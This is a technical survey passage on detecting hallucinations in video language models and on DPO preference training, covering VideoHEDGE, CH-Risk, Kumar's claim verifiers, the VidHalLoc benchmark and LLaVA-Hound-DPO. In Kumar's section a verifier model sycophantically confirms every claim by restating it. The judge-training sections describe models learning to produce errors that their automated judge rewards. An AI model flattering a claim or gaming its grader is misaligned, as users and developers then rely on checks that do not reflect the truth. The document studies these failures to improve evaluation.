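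The table gives their results on 500 captions from the HLVC-Dataset. Precision is the share of marked tokens that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tokens that the model marked. F0.5 combines the two with more weight on precision. The last two columns give accuracy for whole phrases, the first requiring an exact match with the annotators' phrase and the second accepting any overlap.

| Model after training | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Exact phrase | Overlapping phrase |
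|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChat | 35.5% | 5.5% | 17.1% | 4.7% | 13.2% |
| VideoChat2 | 63.9% | 15.3% | 39.1% | 14.2% | 27.5% |
| VideoLLaMA | 56.8% | 12.8% | 33.7% | 12.9% | 28.3% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | 64.8% | 21.4% | 46.1% | 18.4% | 34.5% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 68.6% | 34.3% | 57.2% | 30.1% | 45.6% |

The best model, VideoLLaMA3, found about a third of the wrong tokens, and nearly a third of the tokens it marked as wrong were correct. This is still a large improvement, because it found only 1.6 percent of the wrong tokens before training. Nakada and colleagues also report that it classified 82.9 percent of all tokens correctly, but this figure is misleading. Judging from the other scores, about 21 percent of the tokens in the test were wrong, so a program that marked none would score about 79 percent.

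The inserted errors were a reasonable substitute for real ones. Trained on 500 human-marked captions, VideoLLaMA3 reached an F0.5 of 55.6 percent, against 42.5 percent with 500 machine-made examples. It needed about 5,000 machine-made examples to match the result from human-marked captions, but they cost far less. A more serious limitation is that every caption in the test contained an error. A user's captions will often be entirely correct, and the test doesn't measure how many correct words the model would mark as errors in those.

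### Asking the same question many times

All these methods check the text against the video. Another approach is to look at the model that wrote the answer for signs that the answer is unreliable, such as inconsistency. If a model answers the same question differently each time, it is probably guessing.

*VideoHEDGE* (Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a detector for answers about video. It takes a video, a question and access to the model. The system first gets a baseline answer with the model's randomness set low, which gives roughly its most likely reply. It then turns the randomness up and collects several answers from the original clip, and the same number from copies with slightly different brightness, contrast and color and some added visual noise. These changes are too mild to alter the event in the clip.

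Next, the system groups the answers by meaning, so that "she leaves it on the table" and "the dough stays on the table" count as the same answer. It can do this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. Converting the answers to vectors and grouping those that are close together takes less compute.

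The last step measures the spread. If s_j is the share of the answers in group j, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_j s_j log s_j.

Suppose ten answers to "What happens to the dough at the end?" divide into three groups: seven leave it on the table, two put it in the oven and one puts it in the refrigerator. With natural logarithms,

SE = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

If all ten agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be about 2.30. A high value is a warning. (VideoHEDGE's published formula also weights answers by how likely the model found them and takes an exponential of each group's total, which exaggerates the lead of the largest group. With ten equally likely answers, the same split would give an entropy of only about 0.06.)

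Gautam and colleagues compare this with two other scores. RadFlag is the share of the answers that fall outside the baseline answer's group. If the baseline leaves the dough on the table, RadFlag is 0.3 in the example. Vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE) also uses the altered clips. If c is the list of shares for the original clip and d the list for the altered copies, then

VASE = SE( softmax( c + α(c − d) ) ),

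where α is 1 in their experiments and softmax turns any list of numbers into shares that add up to 1.

They describe VASE as high when the answers are uncertain and also unstable under changes to the video, but the formula can give a lower score when the answers are less stable. If the altered clips give the same 7–2–1 split as the original, VASE is about 1.06. If they give 4–5–1 instead, so that the leading answer loses support, VASE falls to about 0.97. This makes sense as a test of grounding, because an answer that loses support when the picture gets worse probably depended on the picture, while one that stays the same may come from the language prior.

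The test used 490 soccer clips of 3 to 6 seconds, with 1,460 questions and reference answers. Some questions asked only for the main event, such as a goal or a foul, and others asked for short free-form answers. A judge model, Qwen3-30B, labeled an answer as hallucinated if it didn't match the reference, so the labels cover wrong answers of any kind. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The figures are for the version that uses an NLI model to group answers.

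| Model | Task | Semantic entropy | RadFlag | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Main event | 0.495 | 0.504 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2-VL | Free-form | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Main event | 0.618 | 0.593 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Free-form | 0.595 | 0.579 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on soccer | Main event | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned on soccer | Free-form | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.631 |

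VASE did best in every row, but even at its highest score here, it ranks a hallucinated answer above a correct one less than two-thirds of the time. Its advantage also doesn't hold in every setup. When Gautam and colleagues grouped the answers by vectors instead, VASE scored 0.470 for Qwen2-VL on main events, slightly worse than chance.

The fine-tuned model made far fewer errors than the original Qwen2-VL. The judge rejected 1,381 of its 2,920 answers, compared with 2,578 of 2,920 for the original. Semantic entropy and RadFlag were still close to useless on the fine-tuned model, so its remaining errors were evidently not the answers with high uncertainty.

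The main weakness of any method based on spread is that it misses errors the model repeats in every sample. Suppose the model has learned that kneaded dough goes into the oven, and the sampled frames don't show clearly that it stays on the table. The model may then write "she puts the bread in the oven" ten times out of ten. All the answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy and RadFlag are both 0, just as they would be for a correct answer repeated ten times. If the altered clips produce the same sentence again, VASE is 0 too. These scores measure how consistent the answers are, and a strong language prior can make them consistently wrong. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the extra answers contain the same error.

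Long descriptions cause a further difficulty. Two accounts of the same clip may agree on nine claims and differ on the tenth, so neither entails the other and they land in different groups. The method would probably have to compare individual claims, which means many more comparisons. Cost is already a concern with short answers, since grouping them with the NLI model took over 1,000 seconds of GPU time in the larger settings, against 12 to 135 seconds with vectors. (Sun, Zhang and colleagues also generate several candidate answers in SmartSight, but to choose one with fewer hallucinations.)

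### Real scenes joined into a false story

The model's attention is another internal signal, and using it doesn't require repeated answers. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model describes a still image, its attention is scattered across the picture as it writes a hallucinated word and concentrated when the word is right. In a video, attention can also be scattered over time.

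In *Unstitching the Chimera* (CVPR computer vision conference, 2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues use this to look for what they call chimera hallucination, in which a model joins real segments of the video from separate chains of events into one continuous story. For example, a woman might drop a glass in one scene of a film, and a man might sweep a floor in an unrelated scene an hour later. A model that writes "a man sweeps up the glass that the woman dropped" hasn't invented any object or action, so a detector that checks for a woman, a glass, a man and sweeping would find them all.

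Their score, CH-Risk, needs the video, the question and one pass through the model, with access to its internal attention. As the supplement to *Unstitching the Chimera* explains, the method first divides the sampled frames into event segments, placing a boundary where neighboring frames look different and attend little to each other. It then measures how much attention each segment gets just before the model writes the first word of its answer. If there are M segments and it takes at least K of them to account for 80 percent of that attention, the coverage is

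SCR = K/M.

A high value means that the model draws on many separate parts of the video. A second quantity, AETP, runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the frames that get this attention are also the ones that other frames attended to most in the earlier layers, where the model works out how the frames relate in time. The two combine as

CH-Risk = SCR · (1 − AETP).

If the model needs 5 of 10 segments and AETP is 0.4, the risk is 0.5 · (1 − 0.4) = 0.30. Yang and colleagues treat a risk of 0.28 or higher as high.

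When video segments were heavily shuffled to test CH-Risk, the average risk for the open model LLaVA-Video-7B rose from 0.28 to 0.39 and the share of high-risk answers rose from 30 to 49 percent, while accuracy fell from 73.2 to 62.8 percent. This is good evidence that CH-Risk responds to a disrupted timeline, but weaker evidence that a high score on an ordinary video means the model has joined two unrelated events.

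Some questions also require a model to draw on many segments. To count how often someone sprinkles flour, for example, it must attend to every occasion. CH-Risk gave false alarms 22 percent of the time on counting questions. Yang and colleagues reduced this to 10 percent by allowing two or three extra segments when the question's wording or category warranted them.

CH-Risk could flag a false story even if the model tells it the same way every time. But it checks the model's attention before the answer begins, so it gives only one warning for the whole answer. That may be enough for a one-line reply, but in a twenty-sentence description it can't identify the sentence with the false connection. People also can't use it if they rely on a commercial model whose attention they can't inspect.

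### Three verifiers for the same forty claims

Because no signal inside the model is perfect, many developers will try the obvious check of showing a model the picture and the claim and asking whether they match. Kumar tested this on a small scale in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (August 2026) and found that the details of the check determined whether it worked at all.

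Kumar's system answers questions about a video and cites a time for each claim. A small vision model with two billion parameters captions one frame every five seconds. For each question, the system retrieves the five most relevant captions, and a language model with three billion parameters uses them to write the answer as a list of claims with times. The verifier then goes back to the frame at each cited time.

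The test video was *Big Buck Bunny*, a ten-minute cartoon about a rabbit. Of the twelve questions, five were about things that happen in the cartoon, five had a false premise (such as asking for the color of a car when there is no car), and two were about the very beginning or end. The system made 40 claims in its answers. Kumar ran every verifier on the same 40 claims, so any difference in their results came from the verifiers.

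The first version showed the vision model the frame and the claim and asked whether the image supported the claim. The model accepted all 40 claims. It confirmed the claim that the car in the video is blue by saying "The car in the video is blue". Kumar found that such explanations consistently restated the claim.

Kumar calls this sycophancy brought on by a leading question. The claim is part of the model's input, so the probability of "yes" depends on the text of the claim as well as on the picture:

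p(yes | frame, claim).

A model with a strong bias toward answering yes can do so from the text alone, and it can reuse the claim's wording to write a plausible justification.

The second version removed the claim from the vision model's input. The model now simply described the frame, a step Kumar calls blind captioning, and produced a caption from

p(caption | frame).

The captioning prompt doesn't contain the claim, so the claim can't influence what the model reports. If there is no car in the frame, the model has no reason to mention one. The language model that wrote the answer then judged whether the caption supported the claim.

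This fixed the agreement problem but made the judge unreliable. With a strict prompt, it rejected all 40 claims, including some that were nearly identical to the caption. It rejected one claim for saying "squirrel" where the caption had "squirrel character", and another because the caption didn't repeat the time given in the claim. When the prompt told it to accept paraphrases, it rejected none, so neither version could tell true claims from false ones.

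What finally worked was to keep the blind captions and replace the judge with a small NLI model, the same kind of classifier that VideoHEDGE can use to group answers. It accepts a claim only if the caption entails it. If the frame at the cited time doesn't support the claim, the system also tries a neighboring one. The results were as follows:

| Type of question | Claims | Rejected | Caption contradicted the claim | Caption neither supported nor contradicted it |
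|---|---|---|---|---|
| About real events | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a false premise | 14 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| About the beginning or end | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The verifier rejected 11 of the 14 claims about false premises, or 79 percent. Kumar checked the other three by hand and found that they were true but evasive. Asked about a human character, for example, the system had replied that the character was peeking out from behind a rock, which was true of the character in the frame. The last two columns explain part of the success. A caption of a frame without a car won't mention that there is no car, so it rarely contradicts a false claim outright. If the verifier had rejected only contradictions, it would have caught 4 of the 14. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives the overall rejection rate as 68 percent, which doesn't fit these figures. They come to 12 of 40, or 30 percent.)

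The claims about the beginning and end show a limit of checking claims separately. The system often retrieved a frame from the wrong part of the film and described it correctly. The verifier then accepted the claim because it was true of that frame, even though it didn't answer the question.

The perfect result on real events is weaker evidence than it seems. The system wrote its claims from the vision model's captions, and the verifier then had the same model caption the same frames again. The two captions would usually be very similar, so a claim based on the first would nearly always pass a comparison with the second. If the model mistook a rabbit for a cat the first time, it would probably do so again, and the verifier would confirm the error. Blind captioning prevents the claim from influencing the check, but a second opinion on the picture would have to come from a different vision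 model or a person.

Claims from another source carry the opposite risk. The blind caption serves as a machine-written reference, so a true claim fails if the caption leaves out the detail, as it would with an incomplete human reference. A caption of a single frame also can't confirm that one event came before another, or that someone is standing up rather than sitting down.

A verifier that sees the claim can still be useful, even though Kumar's first version failed. FIFA's verifiers see the claim as a question, and the best of them was right about 80 percent of the time. They were larger models that watched the video, while Kumar used a compressed two-billion-parameter model on single frames of one cartoon. Jing and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that a model hallucinates less in a one-word answer than in a long one. Kumar's first verifier also gave short answers, but they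 were wrong whenever the claim was wrong.

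## How far can the detectors be trusted?

Developers have mostly tested their detectors on their own data with their own measures, so the published scores can't be compared. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues released VidHalLoc, a set of paired answers, and used it to run the same test on four dedicated detectors and on eleven general models and video agents acting as judges.

### Two answers that differ in one detail

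VidHalLoc contains 2,000 pairs of answers, 250 for each of its eight error types, covering 1,090 videos from five public collections. Language-model agents built the pairs. Some agents found a suitable fact in a video and checked it. Others, working from text alone, wrote a question and two answers that differ in a single detail. A last agent compared both answers with the footage. In one pair, the true answer is that people are riding horses through shallow ocean water, and the altered answer is that they are leading the horses.

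Two workers and one of the paper's authors then reviewed 800 pairs. The author's choice of error type matched the original label 98.75 percent of the time. Reviewers could also label a pair invalid, so the close match suggests that few pairs were invalid.

Chen and colleagues scored the methods on 800 pairs of answers, 100 of each type. A method judges each answer separately and gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true answer and rejects the altered one. Random guessing would score 25 percent. Chen and colleagues used 100 other pairs to choose one cutoff for each detector that outputs a score.

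| Method | True answers accepted | Altered answers rejected | Both right | Both right: things and properties | Both right: actions, order, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.25% | 84.63% | 83.63% | 93.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.50% | 84.50% | 81.00% | 89.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.63% | 92.75% | 79.50% | 87.4% | 66.3% |
| FIFA | 44.25% | 88.88% | 34.63% | 42.4% | 21.7% |
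| Owl-Con | 67.50% | 59.25% | 33.13% | 42.4% | 17.7% |
| PAC-S | 47.75% | 56.88% | 7.25% | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| EMScore | 66.63% | 37.13% | 6.50% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

The best dedicated detector gets about a third of the pairs right, while two commercial models and an open one with 27 billion parameters get about four-fifths. Part of this gap is probably due to the age of FIFA's verifier in this test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which dates from early 2025. Chen and colleagues didn't try FIFA with a newer one. Some video language models are also poor judges. LLaVA-NeXT-Video got only 2.13 percent of the pairs right because it accepted most answers, whether true or altered.

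### Why similarity scores do worse than guessing

EMScore and PAC-S, which measure how well a text matches the frames, score far below 25 percent because they give both answers in a pair nearly the same score. Suppose the sentence about riding horses scores 0.271 and the one about leading them 0.269. A cutoff of 0.265 accepts both, and a cutoff of 0.275 rejects both. Only a cutoff between the two scores can separate them, and no single cutoff will fall in that narrow gap for many pairs. EMScore accepted or rejected both answers together in about 91 percent of pairs and PAC-S in about 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

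EMScore gave the true answer the higher score in 61.75 percent of pairs, and PAC-S did so in 60.38 percent, so the scores contain a little information. But someone checking a real description has only one version of each claim, so the relevant measure is the AUC, which compares answers across pairs. It was 0.53 for both methods, barely better than chance.

FIFA has a different problem. It rejects more than half of the true answers. Its score is the share of an answer's facts that its verifier confirms, and the cutoff was set at 0.8, so an answer with fewer than five facts fails if the verifier wrongly rejects just one. Jing and colleagues measured this verifier's accuracy at 80 percent. At that accuracy, and if its mistakes are independent, a true answer with three facts would pass only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), which is close to the 44.25 percent of true answers that FIFA accepted.

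### Actions, order and camera movement

The fifteen methods averaged 54.51 percent accuracy on things and their properties, and 34.98 percent on actions, order and camera movement. The gap was almost the same, at 19.12 points, among 198 videos that supplied a pair of each kind, so harder footage doesn't explain it.

PAC-S got none of the order pairs right, and EMScore got 1 percent, as expected of methods that ignore frame order. FIFA got 21 percent right on order and 13 percent on camera movement, compared with 56 percent on counts. In about half of the order and camera pairs, FIFA gave both answers the same score, so no cutoff could have separated them.

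Gemini-3-Flash accepted true answers roughly equally often whether they concerned things and properties or actions, order and camera movement. It rejected about 95 percent of altered answers about things and properties, but only 67 percent of those about actions, order or camera movement. For example, it accepted both answers about the horses. It missed a third of the false statements about what happens in a video, even though each answer in the test makes a single simple statement.

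### What a flag is worth

VidHalLoc has as many altered answers as true ones, but most claims in a real description are true. This matters because even a small error rate on true claims can produce more false alarms than there are errors to find. Let π be the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims that a detector rejects, and a the share of true claims that it accepts. The share of its flags that are correct is

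πr / [ πr + (1 − π)(1 − a) ].

Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false, and that each method's rates from VidHalLoc apply to them:

| Method | False claims flagged (of 10) | True claims flagged (of 90) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.5 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.5 | 4.1 | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 14.7 | 39% |
| FIFA | 8.9 | 50.2 | 15% |

FIFA catches slightly more of the false claims than Gemini-3-Flash does, but about 50 of its 59 flags are wrong. GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-27B are less than two points apart on VidHalLoc's main score, but they also differ greatly in how many of their flags are wrong. GPT-5 rejects more of the true claims, which outnumber the false ones nine to one.

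The assumed share of 10 percent is realistic for at least one kind of system. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined 11,943 claims from a search system that cites videos, and found that between 3.7 and 18.7 percent had no support in the cited video. If 3.7 percent of claims were unsupported, about 65 percent of Gemini-3-Flash's flags would be correct, compared with 6 percent of FIFA's. At 18.7 percent, the figures would be 92 and 27 percent.

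This calculation assumes that the rates for VidHalLoc's answers also hold for single claims in ordinary descriptions, which is doubtful. VidHalLoc's clips average about a minute, so the results may not hold for longer recordings, where pieces of evidence can be far apart. Models wrote the answers and discarded any pair they couldn't confirm from the video. This may have removed facts that models find hard to see, which would make the judge models look more accurate than they are. The errors themselves raise the most serious doubt, because the agents planted them one at a time in otherwise correct answers.

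### Planted and natural errors

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for hallucination detectors, warns that performance on planted errors may not transfer to natural ones. A program creates planted errors by changing a correct text, while natural errors are the ones a model makes when it describes its input.

The clearest direct comparison, *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses still images. Gemini-3-Pro wrote long descriptions of 1,000 images, and annotators corrected the errors, which produced a set of natural errors and a set of clean texts. Another model then planted errors in the clean texts. A third model, which couldn't see the images, tried to spot the planted errors, and any it caught from the wording alone were removed. The models under test had to mark the wrong words and were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

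Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07, and no model scored above 0.13 on natural errors. Gemini-3-Pro found 72 percent of the words in planted color errors but only 10 percent in natural color errors, so a different mix of errors doesn't explain the gap. Gemini-3-Pro made the natural errors itself, which might make them especially hard for it to notice, but other companies' models missed them too.

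This is probably because a detector often has the same biases that led to the error. For example, Gemini-3-Pro described a computer screen and listed the Safari icon in the dock, where it usually is on a Mac. The icon was absent, and most of the models tested missed the error. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) reports that the natural errors of strong image captioners can be subtle for people too.

Planted errors are more useful for comparing detectors than for estimating how many errors they will catch. In *DetailVerifyBench*, the models ranked similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.86. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) found something similar with descriptions of scientific figures. GPT-4o, acting as judge, caught only 7 percent of the hallucinated content that people flagged, yet it ranked four models much as people did. The correlation was 0.80, which is weak evidence with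 only four models.

### Natural errors in video

Nobody has repeated VidHalLoc's comparison on natural errors in long video descriptions. The existing tests are smaller, older or limited to short answers. On Nakada and colleagues' one-sentence captions, even the best trained model missed most of the wrong tokens. VideoChat2 without training had a precision of 21.2 percent, about the same as marking tokens at random. On Liu and Wan's older captions, EMScore ranked three of the five captioning systems differently from the human labels.

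Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, came closer to current practice. They paired a true statement about each of 400 videos with one of two kinds of false statement. For example, if a video shows jars on a table that are partly hidden when a phone first appears, one kind denies that the phone ever appears, and the other claims that the jars are fully visible. The judge had to pick the true statement, so guessing would score 50 percent.

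The best judge depended on the kind of error. InternVL3.5-38B picked the true statement over a denial 86.5 percent of the time, but it still scored 74.6 percent with the video removed, so most of this success didn't depend on the footage. When the false statement changed a detail, it scored about 54 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B scored about 64 percent. Real errors are mostly about details. Among 100 wrong answers from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 73 got the content wrong and only 3 denied the event. A developer who chose a judge by its score on denials would therefore choose InternVL3.5-38B, even though Qwen3-VL-32B did better on the more common kind of error.

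Weng and Huang measured the loss from that choice on natural errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote five answers to a question about each video, and a judge kept the one it scored highest. The first answer was right 44 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to about 48 percent with InternVL3.5-38B as the judge and to about 53 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. A perfect judge would have reached 72 percent, so even the better of the two captured only about a third of the possible gain.

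Asking the judge to reason before it decides doesn't reliably improve its accuracy. In simulated puzzles such as a shell game, where labels in the frames identified every move, written reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 9 to 100 percent. On the natural videos, where the judge first had to find the event, reasoning did not significantly improve any of the four models tested. It lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on denials by 23.5 points. In a separate analysis of 440 wrong answers from this model, it had concluded in 396 of them that the event never happened.

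Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had several models rate real answers about videos on a scale of 1 to 5. Video-LLaVA gave nearly everything about a 4, and fine-tuning it barely helped. GPT-4o's ratings agreed most with those of a panel of text-only models that had reference answers, but agreed less after it read the weaker judges' reviews. The panel included GPT-4o, which may have inflated the agreement. Combining models probably works better if each is competent and they make different mistakes. In *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026), comparing answers from three model families improved the risk ranking of answers by 14 and 18 percent on two tests. Comparing one model's answers across four views of the same video improved it by less than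 2 percent.

### When a detector builds the training data

Many developers use a detector or judge to filter training examples or to choose the better of two answers. In the base-rate example, deleting every claim FIFA flagged would cut the share of false claims from 10 percent to under 3 percent, but it would also delete 50 of the 90 true claims. A model trained on what remained could learn to leave out correct details. If Gemini-3-Flash's rates held, filtering with it would cut the share of false claims to under 2 percent and delete only one or two true claims.

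A detector can be less accurate when it is used to build preference pairs, because it only has to score the better answer higher. On VidHalLoc, FIFA scored the true answer higher in 61 percent of pairs, the false answer higher in 11 percent, and both the same in 28 percent. If a developer discarded the ties, about 85 percent of the remaining pairs would be ranked correctly, far more than FIFA's main score of 34.63 percent suggests. But for order and camera movement, half of the pairs would be discarded, and more than a quarter of the rest would be ranked wrongly. The training data would then contain little reliable feedback about some of the errors that most need correcting in video models.

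A judge that compares two answers can also favor one because of its position. For this reason, *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticizes tests that ask for only one comparison, and uses majority voting instead. Showing each pair in both orders and dropping the pairs where the verdict changes would remove some of this bias, but it wouldn't correct a judge that misreads the video the same way both times.

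When an automated judge labels the preference data, random mistakes in the labels mostly weaken the training signal, but consistent ones can teach the model to make errors that the judge accepts. If the same judge then scores the trained model, those errors count as improvements. Such a study therefore needs people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on the model's own answers, and either people or a different judge to score the trained model.

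## How does preference training work on a video model?

Developers usually start preference training from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate good answers. Imitation alone can leave hallucinations in place, so they add preference training even though collecting more good answers would be simpler.

### What imitation leaves out

A training example for supervised fine-tuning consists of a prompt x, a video v and a good answer y. Training adjusts the model to reduce

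L_SFT = −Σ_i log π_θ(y_i | x, v, y₁, …, y_{i−1}),

where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to the next token and θ stands for its adjustable weights. The sum shrinks as each word of the good answer becomes more likely, given the words before it.

Suppose the good answer for the kneading clip is "She kneads the dough and leaves it on the table", but the model on its own would write that she puts the bread in the oven. The model never writes its own answer during this kind of training, so the false statement never comes up. Making "leaves" more likely makes other words less likely at that point, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But the training doesn't specifically target the false continuation that the model would have written, and the model can still make the same false claim in a differently worded sentence.

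Imitation also copies errors in the examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO for text, points out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but shouldn't state it as fact in half of its answers. Video models often learn from machine-written examples that contain machine errors.

### The parts of the DPO loss

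In DPO, each preference pair has a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (for "winning" and "losing"). Training also needs two copies of the model. One copy, π_θ, learns. The other, the reference model π_ref, is frozen, usually as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For each answer, DPO calculates how much its log-probability has changed since training began:

Δ_w = log π_θ(y_w | x, v) − log π_ref(y_w | x, v),

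Δ_l = log π_θ(y_l | x, v) − log π_ref(y_l | x, v).

The loss for the pair is

L_DPO = −log σ( β (Δ_w − Δ_l) ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In words, the loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues derived this formula from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers first train a reward model r, which scores answers, and then adjust the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from the reference:

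maximize E[ r(x, v, y) ] − β D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ).

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model writes. The second is a penalty for drift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without it, the model could wander into answers that the reward model can't score reliably, or give the same high-scoring answer every time. The derivation, with the video added to the prompt, goes as follows:

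1. The model that best satisfies this goal is π*(y | x, v) = π_ref(y | x, v) · exp( r(x, v, y)/β ) / Z(x, v). It takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Z is a sum over all possible answers that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and it is too large to compute in practice.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, v, y) = β log( π*(y | x, v) / π_ref(y | x, v) ) + β log Z(x, v).
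3. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l at σ( r(x, v, y_w) − r(x, v, y_l) ).
4. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction. Replacing π* with the model in training, π_θ, leaves σ( β(Δ_w − Δ_l) ).
5. Making the recorded preferences as probable as possible is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of this quantity, which is the DPO loss.

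Training no longer needs a separate reward model, because the change in an answer's log-probability, multiplied by β, serves as its reward. Developers can therefore train on a fixed set of answer pairs with an ordinary loss.

### One step in numbers

At the start, the two copies of the model are identical, so Δ_w and Δ_l are both 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. Then

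β(Δ_w − Δ_l) = 0.1 · (2 + 3) = 0.5, and L_DPO = −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474.

The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The pair also has less influence on the next step, because its weight is proportional to σ( −β(Δ_w − Δ_l) ), which has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.38. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make a model's text degenerate.

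With β at 0.5, the same changes would reduce the loss to 0.079, and moving further from the reference could lower it only a little more. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

This calculation does not depend on whether either answer is true of the video. If someone had marked the oven sentence as chosen, the same step would have made it 7.4 times as likely. The video does affect the probabilities, but the loss can also fall because the model has learned a tone or style that chosen answers share. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize ordinary pairs for this reason in *PaMi-VDPO*, and instead keep the answer fixed and use an altered video as the negative example. With ordinary pairs, the model can learn to prefer true answers only through the labels, so it matters a great deal who decides which answer is better.

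### LLaVA-Hound-DPO

Paying people to watch videos and judge a model's answers is expensive. One earlier project on still images spent $3,000 on 10,000 human judgments. In early 2024, models that could look at frames, such as GPT-4V, were also slow and costly to run on video. In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) labeled their data for under $20 by having a language model judge the answers from a written description of each video. The result, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, was the first influential use of DPO on a video model.

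Zhang and colleagues began with 900,000 videos from three collections: WebVid, VIDAL and ActivityNet. GPT-4V received ten frames from each video and wrote a detailed caption. ChatGPT then wrote questions and reference answers from the captions alone. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model, based on the design of Video-LLaVA, to imitate example outputs, using these captions, 240,000 of the question-answer pairs and a large amount of image data.

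The preference stage used 20,000 of the questions. The fine-tuned model answered each one six times, with enough randomness that the answers differed. ChatGPT received the question, the reference answer, the caption and one of the model's answers. It wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 1 to 5 for relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness. In one example, the question was which symbol someone drew second on a sheet of paper. The model's answers included a pound sign, a yen sign and a dollar sign. The caption mentioned a yen sign, so ChatGPT gave the dollar answer 2 out of 5.

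Zhang and colleagues paired a chosen answer that scored 3 or more with a rejected answer that scored below 3. They dropped any question whose six answers all scored 3 or more, or all scored below 3. They trained on the remaining pairs, about 17,000, for three passes with β set to 0.1.

To check ChatGPT's scores, the researchers had GPT-4V score 490 pairs of answers that ChatGPT had already ranked, using the video frames. Excluding ties, GPT-4V preferred the same answer as ChatGPT 71.2 percent of the time on WebVid, 73.9 percent on VIDAL and 73.7 percent on ActivityNet, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. About a fifth of the pairs were ties, so GPT-4V preferred the same answer in only about 58 percent of all the pairs. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47.

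Even this agreement probably overstates how reliable the method is, because GPT-4V also wrote the captions that ChatGPT relied on. If GPT-4V misread the same action both times, the two judges would agree on the wrong answer.

The table shows accuracy before and after DPO, with Video-LLaVA for comparison. The first three rows cover public tests with very short reference answers. The last two rows give averages on a new test, which Zhang and colleagues built from GPT-4V captions in the same way as their training data.

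| Test | Video-LLaVA | Fine-tuned model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 71.8% | 75.7% | 80.7% |
| MSRVTT-QA | 59.0% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| TGIF-QA | 48.4% | 53.5% | 61.4% |
| New test, video collections used in training | 39.4% | 66.1% | 75.5% |
| New test, other video collections | 31.9% | 56.5% | 66.2% |

DPO added an average of 8.1 points on the public tests and between 9 and 10 on the new one. That is a large gain for 17,000 pairs, and it carried over to collections the model hadn't trained on. Some of the corrections were about what the video showed. In one clip, a parrot moves a plastic glass. The fine-tuned model said a person's hand moved it, and the DPO model correctly said the parrot did.

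But ChatGPT graded all of these answers too. On the new test, Zhang and colleagues used the same version that had labeled the preference pairs, so part of the gain there may come from the model learning to write answers that this version scores highly. The new test also seems to favor models trained on GPT-4V captions. After the imitation stages, the fine-tuned model led Video-LLaVA by about 25 points or more on the new test, but by only 3 points on the public tests.

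The public tests are a better guide, though their scores depend heavily on the grader. When three versions of ChatGPT graded the fine-tuned model, its average was 74.8, 62.7 and 67.8 percent. The gain from DPO varied less, from 7 to 10 points. Like other short-answer tests, these are a poor measure of errors in long descriptions.

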